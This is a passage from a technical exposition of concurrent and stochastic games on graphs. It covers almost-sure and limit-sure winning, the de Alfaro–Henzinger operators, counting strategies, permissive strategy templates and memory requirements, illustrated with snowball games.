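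The best strategy can also depend on the numbers. Suppose h also had an edge to a chance state that leads to g with probability 0.6 and to x otherwise. Player 1 should take this edge while q offers only 0.5, and should go to d once q offers 0.9. Chatterjee proved that small changes do little harm in turn-based games. If no probability changes by more than

(η/2) · ((1 + ε/2)^(1/(2n)) − 1),

every memoryless deterministic strategy that was optimal is still within ε of optimal. Here ε is the permitted loss. For 8 states, η = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the permitted change is about 0.000015. The factor 1/2 leaves enough room that the slip about η does no damage here.

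This continuity also holds for concurrent games in which player 2 pays player 1 some amount in every round and the long-run payoff counts. *Continuity of the Value in Stochastic Games* (Solan, 2000) proves that the value of such a game changes continuously with the transition probabilities as long as the supports stay the same. The short proof uses the same polynomials. One step relies on a polynomial changing by no larger a factor than its variables do, which is false even for a square, but the error affects only the size of the bound, and the value is still continuous.

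### Odds that change from round to round

The proof also works if the probabilities change in every round or depend on the whole history, as long as every edge always has probability at least p. For example, an unreliable network may lose more messages at noon than at night. If the probability of losing a message is always above 0 and at most 0.999, a sender who keeps trying succeeds almost surely.

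The proof fails if a probability can sink towards zero. Suppose the courier's ferry sails on morning t with probability 1/2ᵗ, so 1/2 on the first morning, 1/4 on the second, and so on. The probability that it never sails is

(1 − 1/2)(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/8) ... ≈ 0.289.

The ferry has a positive probability of sailing each morning, so the graph is the same as before, but the courier who waits for it gets home with probability only 0.711.

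Now suppose the ferry sails on morning t with probability 1/(t + 1). This also tends to zero, but more slowly. The probability that the courier is still waiting after N mornings is

(1/2)(2/3)(3/4) ... (N/(N + 1)) = 1/(N + 1),

so the ferry almost surely sails at some point. In general, if each probability is below one, the courier gets away almost surely if and only if the probabilities add up to infinity. The sum 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... is only 1, while 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... grows without limit. The average wait with the second ferry is infinite, however, because the chance of a long wait falls so slowly.

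### Infinitely many states

The bound pᵏ also becomes useless if k is infinite, even when p is fixed. Consider a random walk on the whole numbers. From every number above 0, chance moves one up with probability u and one down with probability 1 − u, and 0 is the target. The graph is the same for every u strictly between 0 and 1, but the results for a walk that starts at 1 are very different:

| Probability of moving up | Probability of reaching 0 | Average rounds to reach 0 |
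|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 1/2 | infinite |
| 1/2 | 1 | infinite |
| 1/3 | 1 | 3 |

The 1/2 in the first row is the probability z that the walk ever gets one step below its present position. The walk either moves down at once, or moves up and then has to descend two steps, each with probability z. So z = 1/3 + (2/3)z², which has the solutions 1/2 and 1. To see that the smaller one is correct, let z(t) be the probability of getting one step down within t rounds. Then z(0) = 0 and z(t + 1) ≤ 1/3 + (2/3)z(t)², so z(t) never rises above 1/2. A walk that starts at 10 instead of 1 has to descend ten steps, so it reaches 0 with probability 1/2¹⁰, or about one in a thousand.

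The fixed-point formula gives the wrong answer for the first row. Every number has a path to 0 and the walk can never leave the set of whole numbers, so the formula puts every number in the winning set. From the number n, a straight descent has probability 1/3ⁿ, which is positive for each n but has no positive lower bound. The walk drifts upwards, and its chance of reaching 0 falls as it climbs. The fair walk has no such bound either, so the block argument doesn't apply to it, although it reaches 0 almost surely.

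#### Games that keep returning to a finite set

*Solving Stochastic Büchi Games on Infinite Arenas with a Finite Attractor* uses a random walk of this kind, with u = 3/4, to show why it must assume that the play almost surely keeps returning to some finite set of states. Player 1 has a positive probability of reaching the target from each state in this set that is also in the winning set. There are finitely many such states, so the smallest of these probabilities is positive and can replace pᵏ. Each return to the finite set then starts a new block.

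The proof also needs player 2 to have finitely many moves in each state. The paper gives a state in which player 2 has infinitely many moves, and move j leads to the target with probability 1/2ʲ and to a dead end otherwise. Each of these probabilities is positive, but they have no positive lower bound. If we replace the dead end with a return to the same state, player 2 can play move 1 in round 1, move 2 in round 2, and so on. As with the ferry that sails with probability 1/2ᵗ, the play then misses the target forever with probability 0.289, although the game has only two states.

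The main application is to processes that send each other messages over unreliable channels. A state of the game includes the messages in transit, of which there can be any number. Suppose the channels lose each message with probability 0.01 in every round and a process adds one message per round. A queue with more than 99 messages is then shorter on average after the next round. The play therefore keeps returning to the states with empty channels, of which there are finitely many. Here the winning set does not depend on the exact probability of loss, and an algorithm can compute it even though it may be infinite. If the channels may also duplicate messages, the standard argument that the play keeps returning to a finite set of states requires losses to be more probable than duplications, but it does not depend on the exact probabilities.

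#### Recursive games

A program with recursive calls also has infinitely many states, because the number of unfinished calls can grow without limit. Suppose a procedure returns at once with probability 1/3 and otherwise calls itself twice. The number of unfinished calls then follows the random walk with u = 2/3, so the program ends with probability 1/2. If the procedure returned at once with probability 1/2 instead, the program would end with probability one. Whether a recursive program ends with probability one can therefore depend on the values of its probabilities.

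Brázdil, Brožek and colleagues (2010), in *Qualitative Reachability in Stochastic BPA Games*, studied games of this kind. The state is a stack of tasks, and the task on top determines whether player 1, player 2 or chance replaces it with other tasks. Their polynomial-time algorithm finds the states from which player 1 can reach a target set with probability above zero. Even here, the answer depends only on the graph, because a play that reaches the target does so after finitely many steps, each with positive probability. For probability one, they proved only that the problem lies in NP ∩ co-NP, so both "yes" and "no" answers have proofs that a computer can check in polynomial time.

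Probability one is harder because, as Brázdil and colleagues recall, deciding whether a finite stochastic game has a value above some threshold can be reduced to deciding whether a recursive game ends with probability one. The reduction can be modelled on the random walk. Take a finite game that almost surely ends either at the target or in a trap, and let each task on the stack be one round of this game. If the round reaches the target, the task disappears, and if it ends in the trap, two new tasks replace it. Player 1 can empty the stack with probability one if and only if the value of the finite game is at least 1/2. A fast method for the recursive question would therefore also decide whether a finite game's value is at least 1/2, and Brázdil and colleagues called finding a polynomial-time method for that a long-standing open problem.

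The losing half of the proof can also fail in infinite games. Brázdil and colleagues describe a reachability game in which player 1 has no strategy that wins in the required sense, and player 2 has no single strategy that prevents every player 1 strategy from winning in that sense. If every state has finitely many successors, one of the two players always has a suitable strategy.

Recursive games are even harder if the program can pass information from a finished task to the next one, as a procedure does when it returns a result. Brázdil and colleagues report that, for any fixed ε > 0, no algorithm can distinguish such games with value 1 from those with value below ε, even when the target is just an empty stack.

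## Games in which both players move at the same time

In a turn-based game, player 1 gains nothing by tossing a coin. When both players move at the same time, tossing a coin can let player 1 reach a target with probability one even if player 2 could otherwise prevent player 1 from ever reaching it, because player 2 has to choose without knowing how the coin landed.

### A target that only a random strategy can reach

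In the original snowball game, which de Alfaro and colleagues call left-or-right, the players have the opposite roles from those in the safety procedure's version. Player 1 throws, player 2 stands behind one of the two windows, and "hit" is the target state. After a miss, they play another round.

Player 2 can again dodge every throw if player 1's strategy is deterministic, but if player 1 chooses the window by tossing a fair coin before each throw, it hits with probability one, after two rounds on average. A biased coin also works. If player 1 throws at the left window with probability 0.9, player 2's best reply is always to stand on the right, so each throw hits with probability 0.1. Player 1 then needs ten rounds on average but still hits with probability one.

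Player 1 could also toss all its coins before the game, write down the infinite list of results and play it as a deterministic strategy. For every list, exactly one sequence of positions lets player 2 dodge every throw. Player 2 knows how player 1 made the list but not what is on it, and the probability of guessing an infinite list is zero.

Player 1 does not win surely, since a play in which every throw misses is possible. Sure and almost-sure winning therefore differ here even though the game has no chance transitions, and the difference comes entirely from player 1's randomized choices. De Alfaro and colleagues proved that in a game without chance transitions, a memoryless deterministic strategy that wins almost surely also wins surely. Once player 1 fixes such a strategy, player 2 alone determines the path through the graph, and if any infinite path avoids the target, player 2 can follow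 it.

We can't turn left-or-right into a turn-based game just by letting one player go first. Player 1 hits in the first round if it can see where player 2 is standing, and never hits if player 2 can see where the snowball is going.

### Testing a state by its moves

To win almost surely, player 1 again must be certain of staying in a set Y while having a positive chance of entering a set X. In De Alfaro and Henzinger's definition of the operator APre for concurrent games, a state s is in APre(Y, X) if player 1 has a probability distribution over its moves at s such that, whatever player 2 does, the next state is in Y with probability one and in X with positive probability.

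There are infinitely many distributions, but we only need to look at the moves:

1. Keep every move a of player 1 for which all moves b of player 2 lead only to states in Y. Drop the others.
2. Check that for every move b of player 2 there is a kept move a such that the support of p(s, a, b) contains a state in X.

The state is in APre(Y, X) exactly if it passes the check in step 2. If it passes and player 1 chooses uniformly among the k kept moves, the play stays in Y. For each move of player 2, at least one kept move gives a positive probability of entering X. Player 1 chooses such a move with probability at least 1/k, so the play enters X with probability at least p/k, where p is the smallest positive transition probability.

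Conversely, suppose player 1 has a distribution that meets the definition. It cannot include a dropped move, because player 2 could answer with a move that may lead out of Y. For every move b, it must also include a move that can lead into X against b, because otherwise player 2 could play b and keep the game from moving into X. The state therefore passes the test.

Pre(U) requires a single move of player 1 that works against every move of player 2. Step 2 only requires that, for each move b of player 2, player 1 has some kept move that works against b. Player 1 has to choose without seeing b, so it picks at random among the kept moves. Each time, it has some chance of picking one that works, and a wrong pick does no harm because every kept move stays in Y. In left-or-right, neither throw works against both positions, but for each position there is a throw that hits.

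### Reaching a target with probability one

Suppose player 1 starts in a garden full of snow, where it can play left-or-right for as long as it likes. It can also walk out to the road with two snowballs. The road has no snow and no way back, but player 1 can wait there as long as it likes before throwing.

| State | Throw at player 2's window | Throw at the other window | Player 1's other move |
|---|---|---|---|
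| garden | hit | garden | go to the road, state 2 |
| 2 (two snowballs left) | hit | 1 | wait, state 2 |
| 1 (one snowball left) | hit | 0 | wait, state 1 |
| 0 (no snowballs left) | | | stay |
| hit (target) | | | stay |

If player 2 tosses a fair coin in every round, each throw on the road misses with probability 1/2. With k snowballs, player 1 can therefore win with probability at most 1 − 1/2ᵏ, and it reaches this bound by tossing a fair coin for each throw. The values of states 2, 1 and 0 are 3/4, 1/2 and 0.

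The procedure of de Alfaro and colleagues for almost-sure reachability resembles the turn-based one, but it keeps a list of allowed moves for player 1 at each state and shortens these lists as it goes:

```
make every target state absorbing
U := all states
allow all moves of player 1
repeat
    C := largest set of non-target states in U in which player 2
         can keep the play while player 1 uses only allowed moves
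    U := largest subset of U without C in which player 1
         can keep the play
    allow only moves of player 1 that are certain to keep the play in U
until C is empty
return U
```

We compute C by running the safety procedure with the players' roles exchanged. A state remains in C if player 2 has one move that keeps the play in C against every allowed move of player 1.

| Pass | C | States left | Moves dropped |
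|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | garden, 2, 1, hit | both throws at 1 |
| 2 | 1 | garden, 2, hit | both throws at 2 |
| 3 | 2 | garden, hit | going to the road |
| 4 | empty | garden, hit | none |

In pass 1, player 2 can't keep the play in state 1, because for either position player 1 has a throw that hits. Player 1 can avoid state 0 for ever, but only by waiting. Once we drop the throws, player 2 can keep the play in state 1, and pass 2 deletes the state.

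Removing moves from player 1's lists makes player 1 safer but can also let player 2 keep the play away from the target. The procedure therefore needs an outer loop to check for this after each round of removals. If player 1 could take n snowballs to the road, the procedure would need n + 2 passes, because each pass finds only one more losing state.

Player 1 wins with probability one by choosing uniformly among the moves on the final lists. In the garden, this means throwing at each of the two windows with probability 1/2. The lists from an earlier pass would not guarantee this result. With the lists from the end of pass 1, player 1 would choose each of the two throws and the road with probability 1/3. It would hit player 2 from the garden with probability 1/2. If it went to the road, its first snowball would hit with probability 1/2, and after a miss it would wait in state 1 for ever. Its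 total probability of winning would be 3/4.

The formula νY. μX. (T ∪ APre(Y, X)) from the turn-based case also works here, with the concurrent version of APre. Evaluating it on the example removes states 0, 1 and 2 in the same order as the procedure.

### Visiting a target infinitely often

The formula for Büchi conditions stays the same too:

νY. μX. ((B ∩ Pre(Y)) ∪ APre(Y, X)).

Suppose the play returns to the garden after every hit. The formula then gives the garden and "hit" as the winning set. Player 1 needs two rounds on average for each hit and one round to return, so it visits the target every three rounds on average.

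Now suppose that after a hit, player 1 has to run back to the garden through the front or back gate, while player 2 blocks one of them. If they choose the same gate, the play enters an absorbing state "caught". In the first round of the formula, Y contains all states, so "hit" counts as a target, and the formula removes only 0 and "caught". In the second round, "hit" is no longer in Pre(Y), because player 2 can block whichever gate player 1 chooses. No target state counts then, so X stays empty and the winning set is empty.

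Player 1 can still reach the target once with probability one from the garden. But if player 2 tosses a coin to choose a gate, player 1 escapes with probability 1/2 after each hit and so almost surely gets caught at some point. Randomising helps player 1 make progress, because player 1 can throw again after a miss, but it does not help at the gates, where a single wrong choice ends the game. At the target states, the formula therefore uses Pre, which requires one move that works against every move of player 2.

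For Büchi conditions, player 1 never needs more than a memoryless uniform strategy to win almost surely. For parity conditions with more priorities, de Alfaro and Henzinger showed that player 1 may need unlimited memory. *Bounded Rationality in Concurrent Parity Games* proves that player 1 can win almost surely with finite memory from exactly the states where a memoryless uniform strategy does. If player 1 must play deterministically, memory does not help, because player 2 can predict each move and the game is in effect turn-based, with player 1 going first.

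General parity conditions are also harder to analyse. In a turn-based game, the states outside player 1's attractor form a smaller game that an algorithm can solve separately. In left-or-right, the starting state is outside the attractor of "hit", but player 2 has no move that is certain to keep the play outside it. The standard recursive algorithms for parity games rely on such smaller games, so they fail when both players move at the same time. *Bounded Rationality in Concurrent Parity Games* also reports that the operators of the 2000 paper for general parity conditions later needed corrections. The formula for Büchi conditions, which uses only Pre and APre, needed no correction.

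### Duality in place of determinacy

Turn-based games without chance are determined, meaning that from every state either player 1 has a strategy that wins on every play, or player 2 has one that makes player 1 lose on every play. In left-or-right, neither player has such a strategy, because player 1 may miss forever with any strategy, and against any strategy of player 2 some throw can hit in the first round.

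In place of determinacy, these games have a duality under which player 1 wins almost surely from exactly those states where player 2 cannot force player 1 to lose with positive probability. Player 2 cannot do this in left-or-right, but can from state 1 on the road by tossing a fair coin in every round. Player 1 then either never throws or misses with probability 1/2.

In general, player 2 needs a more careful spoiling strategy. Suppose the play is in the set C of some pass. Player 2 has moves that keep the play in C as long as player 1 uses only allowed moves. But if player 2 made only these moves, player 1 might be able to use a dropped move without risk, because player 2 would never make the move that makes it dangerous. If player 2 instead chose at random among all its moves in every round, the play might almost surely leave C and reach the target.

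De Alfaro and colleagues combine the two. In round j, counting from 0, player 2 makes a move that keeps the play in C with probability

qⱼ = 2^(−1/2^(j+1)),

and otherwise chooses uniformly among all its moves. The first four values are about 0.71, 0.84, 0.92 and 0.96, and the product of all of them is 1/2. There are two cases:

- If player 1 uses only allowed moves while it is in C, the play stays in C for ever with probability at least 1/2 and never reaches the target.
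- If player 1 uses a dropped move with positive probability at some point, player 2 has a positive probability of making the dangerous answer in the same round. The play may then enter a state deleted in an earlier pass, from which player 1 fails with positive probability by the same argument.

This is a counting strategy, in which the random moves become ever rarer but never stop. For reachability, player 2 needs such a strategy only in games with states from which player 1 can win limit-surely but not almost surely, such as hide-or-run. In these games, no finite-memory strategy is spoiling. In all other reachability games, player 2 has a memoryless spoiling strategy.

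### Translating simultaneous moves into turns

Jurdziński and colleagues translate a concurrent game with a Büchi condition into a turn-based game without chance, so that player 1 wins the new game surely from exactly the old states where it wins the old game almost surely. Each round at a state s that is not a target becomes a short exchange:

1. Player 2 names a move b.
2. Player 1 answers with a move a.
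3. Player 2 accepts or objects.
4. If player 2 accepts, player 1 picks the next state from the support of p(s, a, b).
5. If player 2 objects, player 2 names any move b′ and picks the next state from the support of p(s, a, b′). Player 1 receives one visit to a target.

At a target state, player 1 names a move first, player 2 answers, and player 2 picks the next state.

The exchange follows the test for APre. Player 1 sees b before answering because the test lets it use a different move against each b. Player 2 can then object if the answer is unsafe against any of player 2's other moves. Objecting concedes a target visit to player 1, as choosing the successor of a chance state does in the turn-based translation.

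Suppose the play is in the garden and player 2 names "stand left". Player 1 answers "throw left". If player 2 accepts, the snowball hits. If player 2 objects and names "stand right", the throw misses and the play returns to the garden, but player 1 gains a visit to the target. If player 2 objects forever, player 1 collects infinitely many visits and wins.

If player 1 answers "throw left" on the road with one snowball left, player 2 objects and names "stand right", which sends the play to state 0 with only one target visit. If player 1 answers "wait" instead, player 2 accepts, and the play returns to state 1 without a target visit. Player 2 can repeat this forever, so player 1 loses either way.

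After an objection, only player 1's move a still matters, so one extra state for each a is enough. This makes the size of the new game linear in the size of the old one, as Jurdziński and colleagues state. Their definition, however, has one extra state for each pair of moves. If both players have 100 moves at a state, it adds 10,000 states with 100 edges each, when 100 such states would be enough.

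The proof that the translation is correct uses certificates like those for turn-based games. For player 1, the rank must have a positive probability of falling at every state that is not a target. For player 2, the rank must have a positive probability of falling at every target. At the other states, player 2 only needs to be able to make the probability of a rise arbitrarily small, and lowers it from round to round, as in the counting strategy. A certificate for either player in the new game gives that player a certificate in the original game. Turn-based games without chance are determined, so every state has a certificate for one of the players, and duality for concurrent Büchi games follows.

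This was a useful second way to prove the result, because the conference papers of 1998 and 2000 had omitted the detailed proofs. Jurdziński and colleagues also translated co-Büchi conditions, which require the play to visit a given set only finitely often. The new game needs three priorities for these conditions. The group conjectured that a similar translation exists for every parity condition.

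### Recording many winning strategies at once

Player 1 can win by choosing uniformly among the kept moves, but may prefer another winning strategy. *Concurrent Permissive Strategy Templates* (Anand, Baier and colleagues, 2026) describes families of winning strategies for concurrent games without chance transitions. Phalakarn and colleagues had already described such families for turn-based games with chance.

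For a safety condition, the template simply lists the unsafe moves at each state, which are the moves that the safety procedure drops.

For a Büchi condition, the template also records how player 1 can make progress. For each non-target state in the winning set and each move b of player 2, it lists player 1's safe moves that lead to a lower level when player 2 plays b. At each visit to such a state, we add up player 1's probabilities for the moves on each list and take the smallest total. If the play visits a level infinitely often, these smallest totals must add up to infinity over all visits to that level.

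Left-or-right has two lists, {left} and {right}. As with the two ferries whose chances of sailing shrink, player 1 can throw left with probability 1/(k + 1) in round k and still win with probability one. This fails if the probability is 1/2ᵏ, because player 2 can then always stand on the left and have a positive probability of dodging every throw.

Every strategy that follows the template wins, but some winning strategies for Büchi conditions don't follow it. Player 1 can always find a strategy that follows it by giving every safe move a fixed positive probability.

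#### Two robots

Anand and colleagues illustrate the method with two robots on a small grid of white and green cells. In each step, both robots move to the next cell, clockwise or anticlockwise. The controlled robot has to reach a green cell alone. From a white cell, it succeeds if its direction fits the other robot's. Otherwise the two meet on a green cell and must move to white cells before the next attempt. As in left-or-right, the other robot can counter every deterministic strategy, so the template requires the controlled robot to keep trying both directions on white cells, but does not restrict its moves from green cells.

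If each attempt succeeds with probability s, the robot needs (2 − s)/s steps on average. A robot that always tosses a fair coin succeeds with probability 1/2 whatever the other robot does, so it needs three steps on average. This agrees with the simulations, which the researchers ran 10,000 times for different behaviours of the other robot.

The template lets the controlled robot improve by learning. In the experiment, it started with equal probabilities and gradually shifted them towards the direction that fitted the other robot's past moves, which clearly reduced the number of steps against some opponents. For example, suppose the other robot moves clockwise nine times out of ten, and the controlled robot chooses the fitting direction with probability 0.9. Each attempt then succeeds with probability 0.82, and the average falls to about 1.4 steps. If the other robot suddenly reversed its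 habit, the average would rise to about ten steps until the controlled robot adapted. The controlled robot still succeeds with probability one when the habit changes, but it saves steps only while the habit is steady.

#### Adding a second condition

Player 1 can also combine two templates to satisfy two conditions at once, by avoiding the unsafe moves of both and following the progress lists of both. If every state still has a safe move and every progress list still contains one, player 1 can use the combined template to win both conditions from every state where player 1 can win each separately.

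Otherwise the templates conflict. Suppose player 1 is in a hall with two doors, each leading to a room that player 1 can never leave. One room contains target A and the other target B. Player 1 can visit A infinitely often or B infinitely often, but not both. In each template, the door to the other target is unsafe, so player 1 has no move that both templates allow.

Anand and colleagues measured how often conflicts occur. Because no large collections of concurrent games existed, they converted 171 turn-based games from a competition for programs that design controllers automatically. They merged each move of player 1 with the following move of player 2 into one simultaneous round, which changes how the players interact. They picked four of these games with at least 20 states and added one to three random conditions of the same type as the original, drawing 100 samples for each setting. When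 they added one Büchi condition to another, at most 36 per cent of the samples led to a conflict, whatever the size of the target set. Conflicts were most frequent when the target sets contained 60 to 80 per cent of the states, and were more common with co-Büchi conditions.

Four converted games with random targets are weak evidence of how often the conditions of a real design would conflict. Conditions that conflict may still be compatible, because player 1 may have a winning strategy for both that the templates leave out.

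## Winning with probability as close to one as desired

Some concurrent games can be won limit-surely but not almost surely.

### Hide or run

The standard example is a game that de Alfaro and colleagues call hide-or-run. Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues (2024), in *Strategy Complexity of Büchi and Transience Objectives in Concurrent Stochastic Games*, trace it to Everett (1957) and to Kumar and Shiau (1981). Player 1 hides behind a small hill and wants to get home. Player 2 has one snowball. In each round player 1 hides or runs, and player 2 throws or waits:

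| | Player 2 throws | Player 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 hides | safe | hide (another round) |
| Player 1 runs | wet | home |

From "safe", the game moves to "home" in the next round, because player 2 has no snowball left. The states "wet" and "home" are absorbing. De Alfaro and Henzinger use the same game without "safe" and call it Skirmish.

Suppose player 1 runs with probability 0.01 in every round. If player 2 throws in round t, the snowball hits with probability 0.99ᵗ⁻¹ · 0.01, because player 1 may have got home before then. Player 2's best choice is therefore to throw in the first round, and player 1 still gets home with probability 0.99. If player 2 only ever waits, player 1 gets home with probability one, after 100 rounds on average. Running with probability p gets player 1 home with probability at least 1 − p but may take 1/p rounds on average, so reducing the risk to one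 in a million can mean an average of a million rounds.

No strategy lets player 1 win with probability one. If player 1 never runs while player 2 waits, player 2 can wait forever, so player 1 never wins. Otherwise, there is a first round in which player 1 runs with some probability δ > 0. Player 2 can wait until that round and then throw, and the snowball hits with probability δ.

### Progress and disaster

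In the snowball game of the previous section, player 1 also has to take a risk when it stands on the road with one snowball left, but its value there is only 1/2. The value depends on how the chance of progress compares with the chance of disaster.

Suppose player 1 wants to stay in a set Y of states and enter a subset X of Y. A state allows **limit escape** if, for every α, player 1 has a distribution over its moves that makes entering X in the next round more than α times as probable as leaving Y, whatever player 2 does. De Alfaro and Henzinger write Lpre(Y, X) for the set of these states. The operator Apre(Y, X) is stricter because it requires the probability of leaving Y to be zero.

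At the hill, Y is {hide, safe, home} and X is {safe, home}. If player 1 runs with probability ε and player 2 throws with probability q, progress has probability (1 − ε)q + ε(1 − q) and disaster has probability εq. The ratio of progress to disaster is smallest for q = 1, where it equals (1 − ε)/ε. This is 99 for ε = 0.01 and grows without limit as ε shrinks. On the road, player 2 can toss a coin, which makes every throw by player 1 as likely to miss as to hit, so the ratio never exceeds 1.

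### A test that labels the moves

De Alfaro and colleagues found a way to test for limit escape without searching through distributions. The test attaches numbers to the moves at a state, starting with i = 0:

1. Give label 0 to every move of player 1 that cannot lead out of Y, whatever player 2 does.
2. Give label i to every unlabelled move of player 2 against which some move of player 1 with label i can lead into X.
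3. Give label i + 1 to every unlabelled move of player 1 that can lead out of Y only against moves of player 2 that already have a label.
4. Raise i by one and repeat steps 2 and 3 until no new move gets a label.

The state allows limit escape exactly if every move of player 2 ends up with a label.

At the hill, "hide" gets label 0 because it never leads to "wet", and "throw" gets label 0 because hiding from a throw leads to "safe". "Run" is dangerous only against "throw", which already has a label, so "run" gets label 1. "Wait" then gets label 1 because running against it leads home. Both moves of player 2 have labels, so the state passes. On the road with one snowball left, only "wait" gets label 0. Waiting makes no progress against either position of player 2, so the test stops and the state fails.

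The labels also determine player 1's distribution. For a small ε, player 1 plays each move with label i > 0 with probability εⁱ and divides the remaining probability equally among the moves with label 0. (The formula in the 2007 paper divides by the number of the other moves, which must be a mistake.) At the hill, player 1 therefore runs with probability ε, as before.

Suppose player 2 plays a move labelled i. Some move of player 1 with the same label can make progress against it, so progress has probability at least cεⁱ, where c > 0 does not depend on ε. Only player 1's moves with higher labels can cause disaster, and if player 1 has m moves in all, those with higher labels have total probability at most mεⁱ⁺¹. Progress is therefore at least c/(mε) times as likely as disaster, and player 1 can make this factor as large as it likes by choosing ε small enough.

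If some moves of player 2 never get a label, player 2 chooses uniformly among them. Player 1's labelled moves make no progress against these moves, and each of its unlabelled moves can cause disaster against at least one of them. Any chance of progress therefore carries a chance of disaster, and the ratio of the first to the second stays within a fixed bound for every ε.

The test depends only on the supports, that is, on which states can follow each pair of moves. The transition probabilities affect c, but a smaller ε makes up for a smaller c. In turn-based games, player 2's moves never get a label above 0, because at each state one of the players has only one move. Player 1 can therefore make progress without any risk at a state that passes the test, which is another way to see why winning limit-surely and almost surely coincide in these games.

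#### A game that needs higher labels

Let each player pick a number from 0 to n. If the numbers are equal, player 1 wins. If player 1's number is higher, it loses, and if it is lower, they play again. For n = 1 this is Skirmish, with "hide" and "throw" as 0 and "run" and "wait" as 1. In general, the number i gets label i for both players. For n = 2 and ε = 0.01, player 1 picks 2 with probability 0.0001, 1 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise:

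| Player 2 always picks | Progress per round | Disaster per round | Player 1 wins with probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9899 | 0.0101 | 0.990 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.990 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0 | 1 |

A memoryless strategy cannot avoid such small probabilities. To win with probability 0.99 against each number, player 1 must pick that number at least 99 times as often as all higher numbers together. With the numbers 0 to 10, player 1 can pick 10 with probability at most 1/99¹⁰, so an opponent who always picks 10 can make the game last about 10²⁰ rounds on average.

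*Strategy Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games with Safety and Reachability Objectives* (2015) measures this effect by a strategy's patience, the inverse of the smallest positive probability it uses. A game with a single non-absorbing state can require patience exponential in the number of moves, as here. With many states, the required patience can be doubly exponential.

### The limit-sure procedure

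The procedure for limit-sure reachability is the almost-sure one with limit escape in place of escape without risk:

```
make every target state absorbing
U := all states
repeat
    C := largest set of non-target states in U that contains
         no state with limit escape from C, where leaving U is disaster
    U := largest subset of U without C in which player 1
         can keep the play
until C is empty
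return U
```

To compute C, we start with all non-target states in U and delete states that pass the labelling test until none is left that passes. For each test, Y is U, and X is the part of U outside the current set. Here are both procedures on hide-or-run:

| Pass | Almost-sure: C | States left | Limit-sure: C | States left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wet | hide, safe, home | wet | hide, safe, home |
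| 2 | hide | safe, home | empty | hide, safe, home |
| 3 | empty | safe, home | | |

The procedures differ in pass 2. The almost-sure procedure has dropped "run", so player 2 can keep the play at the hill by waiting. The limit-sure procedure still allows "run" with a small probability and keeps the hiding state. Keeping only label 0 in the test would turn the limit-sure procedure into the almost-sure one.

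In a game with several risky states, player 1 needs a different ε at each. De Alfaro and colleagues number the states t₀, t₁, ... in the order in which the last pass deletes them from its candidate set. If M is the largest number of moves available to a player at any state, player 1 replaces ε at tᵢ with ε to the power (M + 2)ⁱ. The risk has to be far smaller at t₁ than at t₀, because the play may return to t₁ many times before it makes progress at t₀.

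### Why player 2 needs unbounded memory

At the hill, player 2 can spoil an almost-sure win, but not with finite memory.

Suppose player 2's memory has finitely many settings and changes by a fixed rule. Player 1, who knows the strategy and can track the setting, hides whenever player 2 might throw and runs whenever player 2 is certain to wait, and so never gets wet. While the play stays at the hill, the settings eventually repeat in a cycle. If player 2 is certain to wait in some setting of the cycle, player 1 runs home there. Otherwise player 2 throws with positive probability in every setting of the cycle. These probabilities have a positive minimum because there are finitely many settings, so player 2 almost surely throws at some point while player 1 hides. Player 1 gets home with probability one in both cases.

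With a round counter, player 2 can use a counting strategy like the one in the previous section and throw in round t with probability 1/2ᵗ⁺¹, that is 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. If player 1 never runs, the snowball stays in player 2's hand for ever with probability

(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/8)(1 − 1/16) ... ≈ 0.578,

and player 1 never gets home. If player 1 does run at some point, player 2 may throw in the same round, but this risk can be tiny. If player 1 hides for 19 rounds and runs in round 20, it fails with probability less than one in three million.

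### Getting home again and again

Now suppose that player 1 has to return to the hill each time it gets home, that player 2 then has a new snowball, and that player 1 must get home infinitely often. De Alfaro and Henzinger's formula for this Büchi condition replaces Apre with Lpre:

νY. μX. ((B ∩ Pre(Y)) ∪ Lpre(Y, X)).

It removes only "wet". With Apre, the formula would next remove the hiding state and then everything else, because home now leads only to the hill.

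Player 1 can no longer use the same running probability on every trip. If it always runs with probability 0.01 and player 2 always throws, it survives 1,000 trips with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, about 0.00004, and infinitely many with probability zero. It has to lower the risk from trip to trip. On the trip after k visits home, let it run with probability

εₖ = 1 − (1 − ε)^(1/2ᵏ⁺¹).

On each trip it gets wet with probability at most εₖ and otherwise gets home almost surely. It therefore gets home infinitely often with probability at least

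(1 − ε₀)(1 − ε₁)(1 − ε₂) ... = (1 − ε)^(1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ...) = 1 − ε.

*Qualitative Concurrent Parity Games* (Chatterjee, de Alfaro and Henzinger, 2008) gives the same formula, but with a stray minus sign in the exponent that would make the probabilities negative. For ε = 0.01, the first three probabilities are about 0.0050, 0.0025 and 0.0013. Against an opponent who only waits, the first trip takes about 200 rounds on average, and each later trip takes about twice as long as the one before.

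This strategy has to count the visits, which takes infinite memory. Bordais, Bouyer and Le Roux (2022), in *Playing (Almost-)Optimally in Concurrent Büchi and co-Büchi Games*, show that every finite-memory strategy for player 1 has value 0 in this game, although the game itself has value 1. With finite memory, player 1's positive running probabilities have a minimum. Kiefer and colleagues explain how player 2 can exploit this in a closely related game. Player 2 randomizes between throwing and waiting until player 1 is almost certainly either wet or in a memory state from which it will never run again, and then only waits.

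#### A clock and one bit

Could player 1 use a clock instead of counting visits? Kiefer and colleagues studied the game with a pause after each round in which nothing happens, so that every return to the hill takes the same time and the clock reveals nothing about the number of visits. Let rₙ be the probability with which player 1 runs in round n:

- If the rₙ add up to infinity, player 2 always throws, and the snowball almost surely hits at some point.
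- If the rₙ have a finite sum, player 2 throws until the remaining sum is tiny and then waits for ever. Player 1 probably never runs again.

A clock alone is therefore worthless as well, but a clock and one bit of memory are enough. Player 1 divides time into phases of fixed lengths. In phase i, it runs with probability ε/2ⁱ⁺¹ in each round until it first gets home, then sets the bit and hides until the phase ends. Each phase is long enough that the probability of failing to get home in time is also at most ε/2ⁱ⁺¹, so the total risk over all phases is at most ε. For ε = 0.01, the first phase needs 2,394 rounds. Without the bit, player 1 would take the risk many times in a phase instead of once.

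Kiefer and colleagues proved that a clock and one bit of memory are always enough to come within ε of the value of a Büchi game. This was new even for finite games, and it also holds for games with countably many states if player 2 has finitely many moves in each state.

#### When a hit is not final

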